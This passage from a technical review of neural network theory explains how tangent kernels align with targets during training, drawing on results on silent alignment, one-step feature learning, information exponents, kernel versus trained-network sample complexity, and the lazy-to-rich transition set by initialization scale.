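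In the lazy regime the added part stays negligible, so the kernel's eigenvalues keep the exponent p. In the rich regime the exponent can rise as high as 3p + q and then fall back to p + q or p + q/2, depending on whether one layer or both have changed substantially. With p = q = 1, it goes from 1 to 4 and then to 2 or 1.5. The exponent overshoots for the same reason that the spike is misdirected. Early in training the first layer learns each direction in proportion to its variance as well as its relevance, so the kernel gives too much weight to the most variable inputs, and later training corrects this. Nakamuta and Teramae assume that the inputs and the target have the same principal directions, so their solution describes how the strength of each direction changes, not how the directions rotate. They found similar changes in simulations of non-linear networks.

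### More layers and more directions

Adding layers strengthens the final alignment but weakens the argument about timing. For a linear network with L layers of weights, Atanasov and colleagues derive a final kernel proportional to

x·[(L − 1)ββ' + I]x'.

With two inputs, the share along the target rises from 2/3 for two layers to 3/4 for three. With L ≥ 3 layers, however, the time to align and the time to learn both grow as σ^(−(L−2)) as the initial weights shrink, so a smaller initialization no longer separates them. In experiments, alignment still came before learning. Shan and Bordelon obtained the same dependence on depth and found that deeper ReLU networks trained on MNIST also ended with more strongly aligned kernels.

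A target with several outputs can depend on several input directions, each with its own strength. The alignment is silent only if the weakest direction aligns before the network starts to learn the strongest. In a two-layer network, this requires 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max) log(s_max/σ²). If the strongest direction is ten times as strong as the weakest, the logarithm must be much larger than 10, which requires extremely small initial weights.

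Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, extended the analysis to high dimension. They study a network UV'x in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units, outputs and directions to learn all grow in proportion. U starts at zero, and V starts with random perpendicular columns of squared length 2ρ. In the limit of small ρ, the input and output directions that the network connects align with those of the target at times of order one, while the loss is still at its initial value. The loss falls later, at times of order log(1/ρ). By time c log(1/ρ), the network has learned every component of the target stronger than 1/(2c), as far as its number of hidden units allows.

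A component of strength s therefore appears at about log(1/ρ)/(2s), which matches the halfway point of the S-shaped curve for a single direction. Simulations with 500 inputs closely followed the predictions. In a network with few directions, the components appear one after another, but in the high-dimensional limit they merge into a continuous process.

Martin and colleagues assume that the inputs are whitened and that every nonzero strength exceeds a fixed lower bound, which guarantees the gap between the two times once ρ is small enough. They also need the hidden layer to be narrower than the input, because with equal widths their initialization would make the network aligned from the start. They measure the alignment of the network's predictions rather than of its NTK, and they study how well the network fits its training data, not how well it generalizes.

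### Alignment that leaves the predictions unchanged

Alignment does not improve generalization in the case with the cleanest proofs. Atanasov and colleagues show that when a linear network learns from whitened data with fewer examples than input dimensions, regression with the network's kernel at any point in training gives the same solution as regression with the kernel x·x', which does not depend on the task.

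The reason is a cancellation that applies to any kernel whose matrix K has an inverse. Take a function h(x) = k(x)'v, a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, and add the spike c h(x)h(x') to the kernel. The vector of similarities k(x)' becomes k(x)'(I + cvv'K), and the matrix K becomes K(I + cvv'K). Kernel regression then predicts

k(x)'(I + cvv'K)(I + cvv'K)⁻¹K⁻¹y = k(x)'K⁻¹y,

exactly as before. The function β·x has this form, because β lies in the span of the training inputs. A spike can therefore raise the kernel's alignment with the labels as far as one likes without changing a single prediction.

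LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023), in *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a linear network. They let a matrix M transform the tangent features, starting from the identity. They then choose M and the displacement of the parameters together, fitting the data exactly while keeping both changes small. If M is free to mix all the features, the kernel becomes

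K₀(x, x') + c (f(x) − f₀(x))(f(x') − f₀(x')),

where K₀ and f₀ are the initial kernel and output and c is a constant. The kernel has aligned with what the network learned, and yet the predictions are those of regression with K₀.

In this model, the overall size of the added term also grows with the displacement that the initial tangent features would need to fit the data, so harder tasks produce more alignment. LeJeune and Alemohammad tested this on 500 MNIST images of twos and threes. One network learned smooth targets that the last-layer features of a random network could represent, and another learned only the signs of those targets, which was harder. They measured alignment using a kernel built from tangent features averaged along the straight line from the initial to the final parameters. The kernel aligned more strongly with the targets in the harder task. High alignment after training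 may therefore be a sign that the initial kernel was poorly suited to the task.

Predictions can change if M is constrained by the network's structure. When separate matrices transform the two sides of each layer's weights, the best fit no longer equals regression with K₀. It favours weight changes concentrated in a few directions, though small changes spread over many directions can still fit the remaining errors. LeJeune and Alemohammad treat M as independent of the parameters, which is not true of a real network, so their result describes a tendency and does not prove what gradient descent will do.

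The cancellation also fails if one adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and replaces K⁻¹ with (K + λI)⁻¹. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out what happens then. They take one gradient step of size η in a deep linear network with mean-field scaling and infinite width. The hidden-feature kernel of layer ℓ starts as K = X'X/D, where the columns of X are the n training inputs and D is their dimension. After the step it is

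K + (η²d/n²) Kyy'K, with d = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6.

The coefficient d is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth, so a single step changes the deeper features much more. Ridge regression with the new kernel multiplies the old predictions by a constant of at least 1. A ridge penalty shrinks predictions to suppress noise, and the spike inflates them again, which restores some of the signal but also some of the noise.

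Whether this trade is worth making depends on the data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no spike can beat the initial kernel with the best penalty. The same is true if the inputs have one especially variable direction but the target is unrelated to it. The spike helps when that direction is variable enough and relevant enough. Suppose that there are half as many examples as dimensions, and that the special direction has variance 11 while every other has variance 1. An advantage is then certain if the squared cosine between the special direction and the target, divided by the variance of the label noise, lies between about 1.3 and 15.7. (Outside this window it may or may not exist.)

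Alignment can also help on a second task. Atanasov and colleagues calculated the error on fresh data of regression with the kernel x·(Aββ' + I)x', where A is the strength of a spike learned earlier. If the new target correlates with β, a larger A lowers the error when data are scarce, and the benefit is greatest when the two targets coincide. This is consistent with the cancellation, because β now comes from earlier data and generally lies outside the span of the new training inputs.

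### Faster training

What alignment does reliably change is the speed of training. In Shan and Bordelon's toy model of features that move to speed up training, the kernel at any moment is

K₀ + γ(yy' − rr'),

where r is the residual and the output starts at zero. The simplest case is one in which y is an eigenvector of K₀. The residual then stays parallel to y, and if a fraction p of the initial loss remains, the kernel has gained γ(1 − p)yy'. This gain adds γ|y|⁴p(1 − p) to the rate at which the loss falls (with the factor of ½ in the loss). The extra speed is zero at the start, greatest when half of the loss is gone, and zero again at the end.

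Silent alignment is possible in this model even though the spike grows exactly as fast as the loss falls, because alignment depends on the size of the kernel's gain relative to K₀. In the two-input example, the kernel started with a total strength of 0.0004 and gained about 0.016 while the loss fell by 1 per cent, so the gain largely determined its shape. From the large start, the kernel began at 400 and gained only 2 over the whole of training.

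Shan and Bordelon compared the toy model with a wide residual network trained on 100 CIFAR images. Shrinking the output scale, and raising the learning rate to compensate, made the kernel align sooner and more strongly. The losses were similar at first, then fell faster in the networks whose kernels had begun to align.

### What an activation function adds

The linear networks above can all align without an activation function, because non-linearity in the parameters is enough. But in networks with several outputs, an activation function allows a finer kind of alignment. Each output has its own tangent features and therefore its own kernel. Shan and Bordelon asked whether each kernel aligns especially with its own target, which they call specialization. They argue that linear networks cannot specialize when their targets are similar enough to one another, and a four-layer linear network with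 ten outputs showed no specialization. But in a two-layer ReLU network trained on the ten MNIST digits, each output's kernel aligned more with its own digit than the other outputs' kernels did.

The difference comes from which hidden units are active. The output weights contribute the same hidden-feature kernel to every output, so specialization must come from the first layer's contribution, which depends on which units each input activates. Every unit is always active in a linear network, while different classes activate different units in a ReLU network. For well-separated clusters in a ReLU network, Shan and Bordelon estimate that the first layer's contribution grows about twice as fast toward an output's own target as toward another's. Simulations with ten clusters were consistent with this estimate.

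They also made an approximate calculation for a two-layer ReLU network with one output, using random inputs and labels chosen by coin flips. They assumed that training never switches a unit on or off for any training input and that the outputs correlate positively with the labels. Under these assumptions, the hidden-feature kernel grows about n/2 times as fast along the label vector as along an average direction early in training, where n is the number of examples. The rest of the NTK grows equally in all directions. The networks they trained behaved as predicted, and their kernels aligned strongly with the labels even though the labels contained no signal.

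## Proofs for networks with non-linear activations

For a two-layer linear network, one can follow the kernel from the start of training to the end. A non-linear activation usually makes this impossible, but theorists can still describe the first gradient step when the network and the dataset are both large. Most of the proofs concern a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

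which learns a single-index target y = g(β·x) + noise. Here β is a unit vector, g is a function of one variable, and the d coordinates of each input are independent standard Gaussians. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width m grow in proportion. The input weights wᵢ start in random directions with length about 1, and the output weights aᵢ start at random with size about 1/√m.

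Training first changes the input weights with a single gradient step, then fits new output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples. This regression is kernel regression with the network's new hidden-feature kernel, so its test error shows whether the step improved that kernel. Fresh examples matter because a spike built from the same examples as the regression can leave the predictions unchanged, as it did in linear networks.

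### A spike along the label-weighted inputs

The network's initial output is close to zero, so the residual is almost exactly −y. The gradient step then moves wᵢ by about

ηaᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼσ'(wᵢ·xⱼ)xⱼ,

where σ' is the slope of the activation and η is the step size, rescaled to cancel the prefactor 1/√m. In his slides, Moniri (2024), in *Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, splits the slope into its average, c₁, and a remainder with mean zero. The average contributes ηc₁aᵢβ̂, with

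β̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

Every unit therefore moves along the same direction β̂, but by a different distance and with a different sign. The remainder of the gradient varies from unit to unit and largely averages out. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that its share of the gradient is at most of order (log n)²/√n. The new weight matrix is thus close to the old one plus the rank-one matrix ηc₁aβ̂'.

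The vector β̂ is the same label-weighted average of the inputs that drives a linear network early in training. It is a noisy estimate of the target direction β. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the cosine of the angle between the two as

|t₁| / √(t₁² + (d/n)(E[g²] + s²)),

where t₁ is the strength of the linear part of g, E[g²] is the variance of the clean labels and s² is the variance of the noise. Take the target z + (z² − 1), where z = β·x, with noise variance 0.5 and 300 input dimensions. With 1,000 examples the cosine is 0.70, so the spike points 46 degrees away from β. With 10,000 examples the angle falls to 18 degrees.

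If the labels are pure noise, β̂ has no tendency to point along β, but its length is still about s√(d/n), so the weights gain a spike anyway. A spike in the weights is therefore evidence that the features have moved, but we need its direction to tell whether they moved toward the signal.

### Small steps and large steps

On a new input x, the step changes the i-th unit's input by ηc₁aᵢ(β̂·x), which is of order η/√m. Ba and colleagues compare two step sizes, one that stays constant as the network grows and one that grows as √m.

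With the constant step, each unit's input barely changes, so its activation changes by roughly the slope σ'(wᵢ·x) times the change in input. The slope averages to c₁, so the units together gain a function proportional to β̂·x, which is linear in x. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues proved that regression on the trained features has the same test error as regression on linear features with added noise. Regression on such features can fit only the linear part of the target, so it cannot beat the best linear model.

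In the limit of large n, d and m, the small step lowers the test error below that of the initial features whenever η, c₁ and t₁ are all nonzero, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions. The gain shrinks toward zero as the width grows relative to n and d. With n proportional to d, the updated features still cannot beat the best linear model. The same limit applies to the initial hidden-feature kernel, the initial NTK, and any smooth kernel that treats all input directions alike.

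A step of order √m changes each unit's input by about as much as its initial value. This is the scaling of the maximal-update parametrization, and it lets the features escape the linear limit. After the step, a unit's input is roughly κz + ξ, where ξ is random and κ depends on the unit's output weight. Because the output weights vary, some units have moved by a useful amount, and averaging over those units removes ξ. Ba and colleagues measure how well this can work by

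τ = min over κ of E[(g(z) − E_ξ σ(κz + ξ))²].

If g and σ are both the error function, an S-shaped curve, then κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly and τ = 0. Ridge regression on the trained features then has an error of order d/n, whereas the error of the fixed kernels stays above the variance of the target's non-linear part however large n/d is. If both functions are tanh, the trained features also give a lower error than the fixed kernels once n/d is large enough.

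The general bound on the error is 10τ plus terms that shrink as n/d grows. It therefore proves an advantage only if the activation suits the target well enough to make τ less than a tenth of the non-linear part. Ba and colleagues stress that this holds only for specific pairs of activation and target, and they expect most targets to need more than one step.

### Several spikes in the features

Moniri and colleagues worked out what happens between these two step sizes. Expanding the activation in powers of the change in its input gives, for the i-th unit, the new terms

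c₁ᵏcₖηᵏaᵢᵏ(β̂·x)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where cₖ is the average k-th derivative of the activation divided by k!. Each term adds a spike to the matrix of hidden activations, and that spike carries the k-th power of β̂·x. Whether it stands out depends on the step size. Since aᵢ is of order 1/√m, the k-th spike is larger than the initial feature matrix by a factor of order ηᵏm^((1−k)/2). If η grows as n^α, this factor grows only when α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k).

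| Exponent α | Step size for n = 1,000 | Spikes in the features | Powers of β̂·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | 1 | first |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | 2 | first and second |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13.3 | 3 | first to third |

The step sizes omit constant factors. The weights have one spike in every row of the table. The extra spikes come from the activation's non-linearity, since a linear activation has only the k = 1 term. ReLU adds a spike for the square, but an odd activation such as tanh does not, because its c₂ is 0.

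These spikes change the predictions. In the first range, the network learns only the linear part of the target. In the second, if c₂ is nonzero, it also learns some of the quadratic part, which lowers the test error further by an amount proportional to t₁⁴t₂², where t₂ is the strength of the quadratic part. t₁ appears because the square of β̂·x is useful only if β̂ points toward β.

Moniri and colleagues checked this by training a 500-unit ReLU network on 1,000 examples in 300 dimensions. They used two targets with the same linear part, one with added noise and the other with an added quadratic term, each of variance 1. As theory predicts, the errors for the two targets fell together up to a step size of about n^(1/4), then separated as the network began to fit the quadratic term.

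### The kernel as a stretch of the input space

A recent theorem describes the new kernel directly. For a wide network, the hidden-feature kernel is the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x') over the distribution of the units' weights. At initialization this distribution is Gaussian with covariance I/d. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, proved that after the step one can replace it, with a vanishing error, by a Gaussian with covariance Γ/d, where

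Γ = A·I + B·ββ'.

Such a weight vector is Γ^½w, with w drawn from the original distribution, and (Γ^½w)·x equals w·(Γ^½x). The new kernel is therefore the old one applied to transformed inputs:

k₁(x, x') = k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½x').

The transformation stretches the input space by √(A + B) along β and by √A in every other direction. With the step size defined as above,

B ≈ η²c₁²t₁² d/m and A ≈ 1 + η²c₁²(d/m)(E[g²] + s²)/n.

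Lobo and colleagues define the step size differently and use one symbol for both c₁ and t₁. The stretch along the target grows with the step size, the average slope of the activation and the linear part of the target. The label variance, including noise, enters only through A, which stays close to 1.

For a ReLU network, Lobo and colleagues calculated which eigenvalues grow. The spike raises the eigenvalue of β·x by B/(4d) but doesn't raise those of linear functions of the perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of the kernel's top eigenfunction, which is nearly constant, grows by B/(2πd), and the eigenfunction gains a small quadratic component in β·x. Suppose, for example, that d = m = 300, n = 1,000, η = 6 and t₁ = 1, and that the labels have total variance 3.5. ReLU has an average slope of ½, so B is about 9 and A is about 1.03.

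| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue before the step | Eigenvalue after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear along β | 0.0008 | 0.0084 |
| Linear along any perpendicular direction | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |
| Nearly constant | 0.159 | 0.169 |

Gradient descent on the output weights would now learn the linear function along β about ten times as fast as before. None of the initial patterns disappears, because each eigenvalue provably keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original size.

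The formula for Γ is simpler than the kernel of any one network because it averages over training sets. Lobo and colleagues note that, for a given training set, the weights have their spike along β̂. Averaging spreads the error in β̂ evenly over all directions, which produces the small addition to A. In a single network, that error stays in one direction and tilts the stretch away from β, by 46 degrees in the earlier case with 1,000 training examples.

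Lobo and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 400 hidden units on 300-dimensional inputs. As the number of examples grew, its test error approached that of regression with k₁, even though the kernel had β built in and the network had to learn β from the examples.

These results concern the hidden-feature kernel and not the rest of the NTK, which for this network is

(1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ²σ'(wᵢ·x)σ'(wᵢ·x') x·x'.

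This part contains the same weights, so the step changes it too, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs and a target with a nonzero linear part.

### Targets without a linear part

The last assumption excludes some simple targets, such as y = z² − 1. For this target, the inputs x and −x have the same label and cancel in the average β̂, leaving only sampling noise. Moniri and colleagues show that when t₁ = 0, the step does not change the limiting error.

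Theorists classify such targets by writing g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. The first three after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent ℓ is the lowest positive degree that appears in the sum. The one-step theorems cover only targets with ℓ = 1.

For larger ℓ, the gradient still carries some information about β, but only in the remainder that the rank-one approximation drops. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) expands the gradient for a ReLU unit with weights w. If the target has no linear part, the leading term is proportional to Hw, where H is the target's average Hessian. For y = z² − 1, H = 2ββ', so the unit moves along β by an amount proportional to β·w. For a random unit vector w, β·w is of order 1/√d, so the signal is weak. Each further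 order of the expansion is weaker by another factor of 1/√d and takes more examples to detect.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that a single large step needs about d^ℓ examples to find the direction. If the number of examples is smaller by a factor of any fixed power of d, the network does no better than with random features. They compare this with two methods that take many small steps and use each example once. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about d^(ℓ−1) examples, and a smoothed version needs about d^(ℓ/2). For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of examples are as follows:

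| Information exponent ℓ | Example | One large step | Many small steps | Many small steps, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | z² − 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Taking a few more large steps, each on a fresh batch of about d examples, does not help with these single-index targets, but it can help with a target that depends on several directions. Suppose the target is z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are coordinates of the input. The first step finds the direction of z₁. For a given z₁, the rest of the target is linear in z₂, so the second step can find that direction too. Dandi and colleagues call this a staircase, because learning each direction makes it possible to learn the next. For z₁ + z₂z₃, knowing z₁ does not help find z₂ or z₃, and no finite number of these steps finds either one.

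In a simulation with 256 dimensions, even a single step greatly reduced the test error on z₁ + z₁z₂. Once the features can represent functions of z₁, random features suffice for the linear dependence on z₂. The same step did not improve on random features for z₁ + z₂z₃.

Ordinary training reuses its examples, which changes the argument. The average β̂ contains the term yⱼxⱼ/n, so after a large step, the i-th unit's input on the training example xⱼ contains a term proportional to yⱼ|xⱼ|²/n, which is not small when n is proportional to d. At a second step on the same batch, the slope σ'(wᵢ·xⱼ) then depends on the label yⱼ, so the gradient can contain averages of y²x and y³x as well as yx. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero but the average of y³z is 324, so a second step on the same examples can detect a direction that fresh batches of the same size would miss. For y = z² − 1, symmetry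 makes all these averages zero, so this mechanism does not detect the direction.

### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

A kernel that treats all input directions alike gives no extra weight to β. In 100 dimensions, it assigns the same eigenvalue to all 171,600 independent patterns of degree three, so a target that needs only one of them is as hard to learn as any other degree-three target.

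Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, made this precise for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. For any whole number ℓ and any fixed δ > 0, no regression method with such a kernel can beat the best polynomial of degree ℓ if n is below d^(ℓ+1−δ). Kernel ridge regression with little regularization reaches this limit once n exceeds d^(ℓ+δ). The result covers the infinite-width NTK of fully connected networks of any depth with the usual Gaussian initialization. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, regression with such a kernel does no better than predicting a constant until n is close to d³.

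In simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, Ghorbani and colleagues found that a model linear in the tangent features of the first layer learned a quadratic target but failed on a sum of cubic terms xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ. A network with hidden weights along the coordinate axes fitted the cubic target much better. The researchers chose those weights knowing the target, so the comparison shows that suitable features exist, but not whether gradient descent would find them.

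Ghorbani and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a single unit learns a target that is also a single unit, σ(w·x). Fixed features have trouble with this target. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), Yehudai and Shamir note that low-degree polynomials cannot express even one ReLU unit if its weights are large. They also prove that for any given set of random features, there is a unit those features cannot approximate unless the number of features or the size of their coefficients is exponential in the input dimension d.

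Damian and colleagues proved a separation for a larger class. Their target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r of the d directions. Methods with a fixed kernel need about dᵖ examples, whereas their training procedure needs about

d²r + drᵖ.

With d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, this is about 10,000 examples compared with 100 million, ignoring constants. The procedure first subtracts the best linear fit from the labels. It then takes one large step on the hidden weights, with enough weight decay to erase their initial values. The new weights are close to multiples of Hw, so they lie almost entirely in the span of the r relevant directions. The output layer then only has to fit a polynomial in r dimensions.

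In the formula, the d² comes from detecting Hw, and the rᵖ comes from fitting the polynomial afterwards. Damian and colleagues think that the extra factor of d in the second term comes from using the same examples in both stages. The theorem requires H to have rank r, so that the step reveals every relevant direction. Without this condition, learning some targets that depend on a single direction takes about d^(p/2) examples with any method that uses the labels only through averages of the form y·h(x). These methods include gradient descent on the squared loss with fresh examples, but a second step on a reused batch need not have this form.

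In a ten-dimensional experiment, the target was the sum of a quadratic and a quartic Hermite polynomial in x₁, each contributing half of the variance. Random features and the linearized network learned only the quadratic half. The trained network learned both halves, even with 100 hidden units. It used the quadratic part to find the x₁ direction and then fitted the whole function along it, so its error fell without levelling off halfway.

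The learned features also transfer to a second task. Damian and colleagues trained on a mixture of a quadratic and a cubic term, then retrained only the output layer on the cubic term alone. When the first task had fewer than d² = 100 examples, the second needed about d³ = 1,000 before the error improved. When the first task had at least 100, a handful of examples in the second improved the error somewhat. According to their theorem, the second task needs about rᵖ examples, independent of d. Yang and Hu showed that pretraining in the NTK limit has no such benefit if one discards the output layer.

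These separations support all three claims: the features move, they move toward the signal, and this movement lowers the test error. But the inputs have no preferred direction, which is the least favourable case for a kernel. If the inputs varied most along the relevant directions, a fixed kernel would start with some of the alignment that the network has to learn.

### The small edge that training amplifies

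In the ten-dimensional experiment, the initial kernel learned half of the target. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a network's initial output is zero and its initial tangent kernel does no better than always predicting zero, gradient descent cannot succeed.

Their theorem concerns gradient descent that still works when each gradient contains an error of size up to τ, as it would if one estimated the gradient from a finite sample. Suppose that such training achieves a lower squared loss than the zero prediction. Then the initial tangent kernel can also beat the zero prediction, by an edge of at least

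τ² / (2C²),

where C bounds the size of the network's output and tangent features. The proof is short. If the initial gradient were smaller than τ, the permitted error could cancel it and training would never start. The gradient must therefore be at least τ. At initialization the linearized network has the same gradient, so a small step lowers its loss too.

The guaranteed edge can be too small to notice in practice. Estimating the gradient from N examples gives an error of order C/√N, which makes the edge about 1/(2N). With 10,000 examples, the edge is about 0.00005, while predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5 for labels ±1 (with the usual factor of ½).

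Malach and colleagues also built an example in which the tangent kernel's edge is this small compared with what training achieves. The label is the product of k hidden bits from a longer string, each +1 or −1. If all the bits are fair coins, no single bit is correlated with the label, so they replaced a fraction of the inputs with ones whose bits are more likely to be +1, which gives a linear predictor a slight edge. In their specially designed network, one gradient step uses that edge to pick out the k relevant bits, after which the network outputs their exact product. The loss falls to zero, but the tangent kernel's edge is at most half the fraction of biased inputs, and that fraction can be arbitrarily small.

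An ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units behaved similarly on strings of 128 bits with k = 7. It learned the product when some inputs were biased, while the best tangent-kernel predictor barely improved on a loss of 0.5.

The result depends on the network's initial output being zero or very close to it. Malach and colleagues constructed problems that gradient descent solves from other starting points, even though no kernel of reasonable size has a significant edge. With the squared loss, some other random choice of parameters does then give a tangent kernel with an edge, but making that choice requires knowing the input distribution.

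When the network's initial output is small or zero, as is usual, feature learning amplifies an advantage the initial kernel already has. The kernel's test error is therefore a poor guide to what training can achieve, because a kernel that appears no better than guessing may still have enough signal for gradient descent to amplify.

### Many features at once

Single-index targets have one direction to find, but realistic tasks presumably involve many, which makes exact theories hard to solve. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) estimate only how the required number of examples scales with width and dimension. They consider the distribution of networks that long, noisy training with weight decay would produce. If the ridge parameter is of order one, training needs at least on the order of −log P examples, where P is the probability that a random untrained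 network's output already aligns with the target. If P is e^(−1000), this lower bound is on the order of a thousand examples.

To estimate P, Rubin and colleagues compare a few patterns that the hidden units might form. The units may all stay random, they may all respond more strongly to one feature, or a few of them may specialize in it. The least improbable pattern predicts both the number of examples and the kind of feature learning. If M of the m units in a layer specialize in a feature Φ, the next layer's kernel gains the term

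(M/m) σ(Φ(x))σ(Φ(x')),

which is again a spike. The method extends to three-layer networks and attention heads, but its arguments are heuristic, and the alignment in its bound is that of the network's output and not of its kernel.

With many features of unequal importance, the error can fall as a power of the number of examples, n. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derived the exponents for the best possible learner when the target is a two-layer network. The target has k hidden units, with k proportional to d, and the output weight of the i-th unit falls off as i^(−b), with b > ½.

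Each hidden unit of the target is a feature, and the learner can recover the i-th one only if

(n/d)vᵢ² / (noise variance + error)

exceeds a threshold set by the activation, where vᵢ is the unit's output weight. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one at a time, and each time the learner's overlap with the new feature jumps from zero. The number of learned features grows as (n/d)^(1/(2b)), and the error is proportional to that number times d/n. While features remain to be learned, the error therefore falls as n^(1/(2b) − 1). After that it falls as 1/n. With b = 1, for example, four times as many examples double the number of learned features and halve the error, until the learner has found them all.

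By contrast, the results of Ghorbani and colleagues imply that if the units use tanh, which has no quadratic part, a fixed kernel that treats all directions alike learns only the linear part of such a target until n approaches d³. For d = 200, that is 8 million examples. Nguyen and Barbier used the Adam optimizer to train networks with 100 hidden units on targets of this dimension. In that setting, the theory predicts that features can already be recovered with tens of thousands of examples.

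When their width was close to the number of learnable features, the trained networks followed the predicted exponents apart from a small gap. Wider networks had higher test error because they fitted directions that the data could not yet determine. With 40,000 examples, a network narrower than the target outperformed one as wide as the target. The derivation is heuristic, although simulations agree with it. It covers only activations without a quadratic part.

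## Experiments that vary the regime or the activation

The theorems so far cover simple inputs and, for non-linear activations, usually only a few gradient steps. To see what happens on images or after full training, researchers train the same network on the same task several times and vary only how lazy the training is, usually by changing the output scale or the size of the initial weights. Any difference in test error is then due to the regime.

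A large output scale keeps the tangent features from aligning with the signal, but it also affects how smooth the learned function is, how quickly the optimizer converges and how much the result depends on the random initialization. Any of these could account for a difference in test error, so varying the scale does not show how the regime caused that difference.

### Imitating a small network

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2018 and 2019. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 50 hidden units to imitate one with three, using 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions. They paired the hidden units so that the output started at zero, and varied the size of the initial weights. The test loss rose with the size of these weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linearized network. They also recorded the lowest test loss at any point in training, to check that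 the lazy networks did not do worse merely because training wasn't stopped early.

In a second version, the network saw fresh examples at every step, so it could not overfit. With small initial weights it learned the task well, but with large ones it settled at a higher loss. The lazy network's problem in this case was that its nearly fixed features could not represent the target. (At intermediate sizes, training was so slow that the loss was still falling when the researchers stopped.)

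They also varied the width. Wide networks had a high test loss with the NTK prefactor 1/√m, but the loss stayed close to zero with the mean-field prefactor 1/m. This agrees with the theory of output scale, but the task favours feature learning by design, because only three directions matter and a network in the rich regime can turn its weights toward them.

### From a kernel solution to a sparse one

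Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a model that shows what the initial scale does to the final solution. Its output is linear in the input,

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ = β·x,

but each coefficient βᵢ is a difference of two squared weights. All the weights start at the same size σ, so the output starts at zero.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. By the end of training uᵢ² = σ²e^(gᵢ) and vᵢ² = σ²e^(−gᵢ), where gᵢ is the accumulated push on coordinate i. This gives

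βᵢ = 2σ² sinh(gᵢ).

The vector g is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If σ is large, a small g fits the labels. For small g, sinh(g) is nearly equal to g, so β is also nearly a weighted sum of the training inputs. This is kernel regression with the kernel x·x', which gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients βᵢ². If σ is small, g has to be large, where sinh grows exponentially, so a coordinate that is slightly larger in magnitude in g becomes much larger in β. As σ goes to zero, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of |βᵢ|, which tends to have few nonzero coefficients.

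Woodworth and colleagues proved that for every σ in between, a model that fits the data does so with the smallest possible value of

Σᵢ σ² q(βᵢ/σ²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

The function q behaves like z²/4 for small z and like |z| log|z| for large z, so the preference changes smoothly from one kind of solution to the other.

The tangent kernel follows from the same formulas. The gradients with respect to uᵢ and vᵢ are 2uᵢxᵢ and −2vᵢxᵢ, so after training

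K(x, x') = 4 Σᵢ √(βᵢ² + 4σ⁴) xᵢx'ᵢ.

The models with σ = 0.01 and σ = 10 fit the same data, but only the first has a kernel that reflects what it learned. With σ = 0.01, a coordinate with coefficient 0.5 ends up with 2,500 times as much weight in the kernel as a coordinate with coefficient zero. With σ = 10, the two weights differ by about three parts in a million.

If only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero, the sparse solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the kernel solution needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 1,000, this is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, ignoring constants. A preference for few nonzero coefficients would not help if the target depended about equally on all the coordinates.

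A small σ also slows training, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle of the loss and training takes a long time to leave its neighbourhood. The fewer the examples, the smaller σ has to be. This two-layer model may need an exponentially small σ to come close to the sparse limit, but versions with three or more layers can do so with a much less extreme value. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale that still generalizes.

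They found a similar transition in matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries. They fitted a product UV' of two randomly initialized matrices to 60 of the 100 entries of a ten-by-ten, rank-one matrix. With a small initialization the model recovered the missing entries, but with a large one it fitted the 60 entries and left the others at their random initial values. The transition occurred where the variance of the initial weights times the width was about 1, so a wider model needed smaller initial weights.

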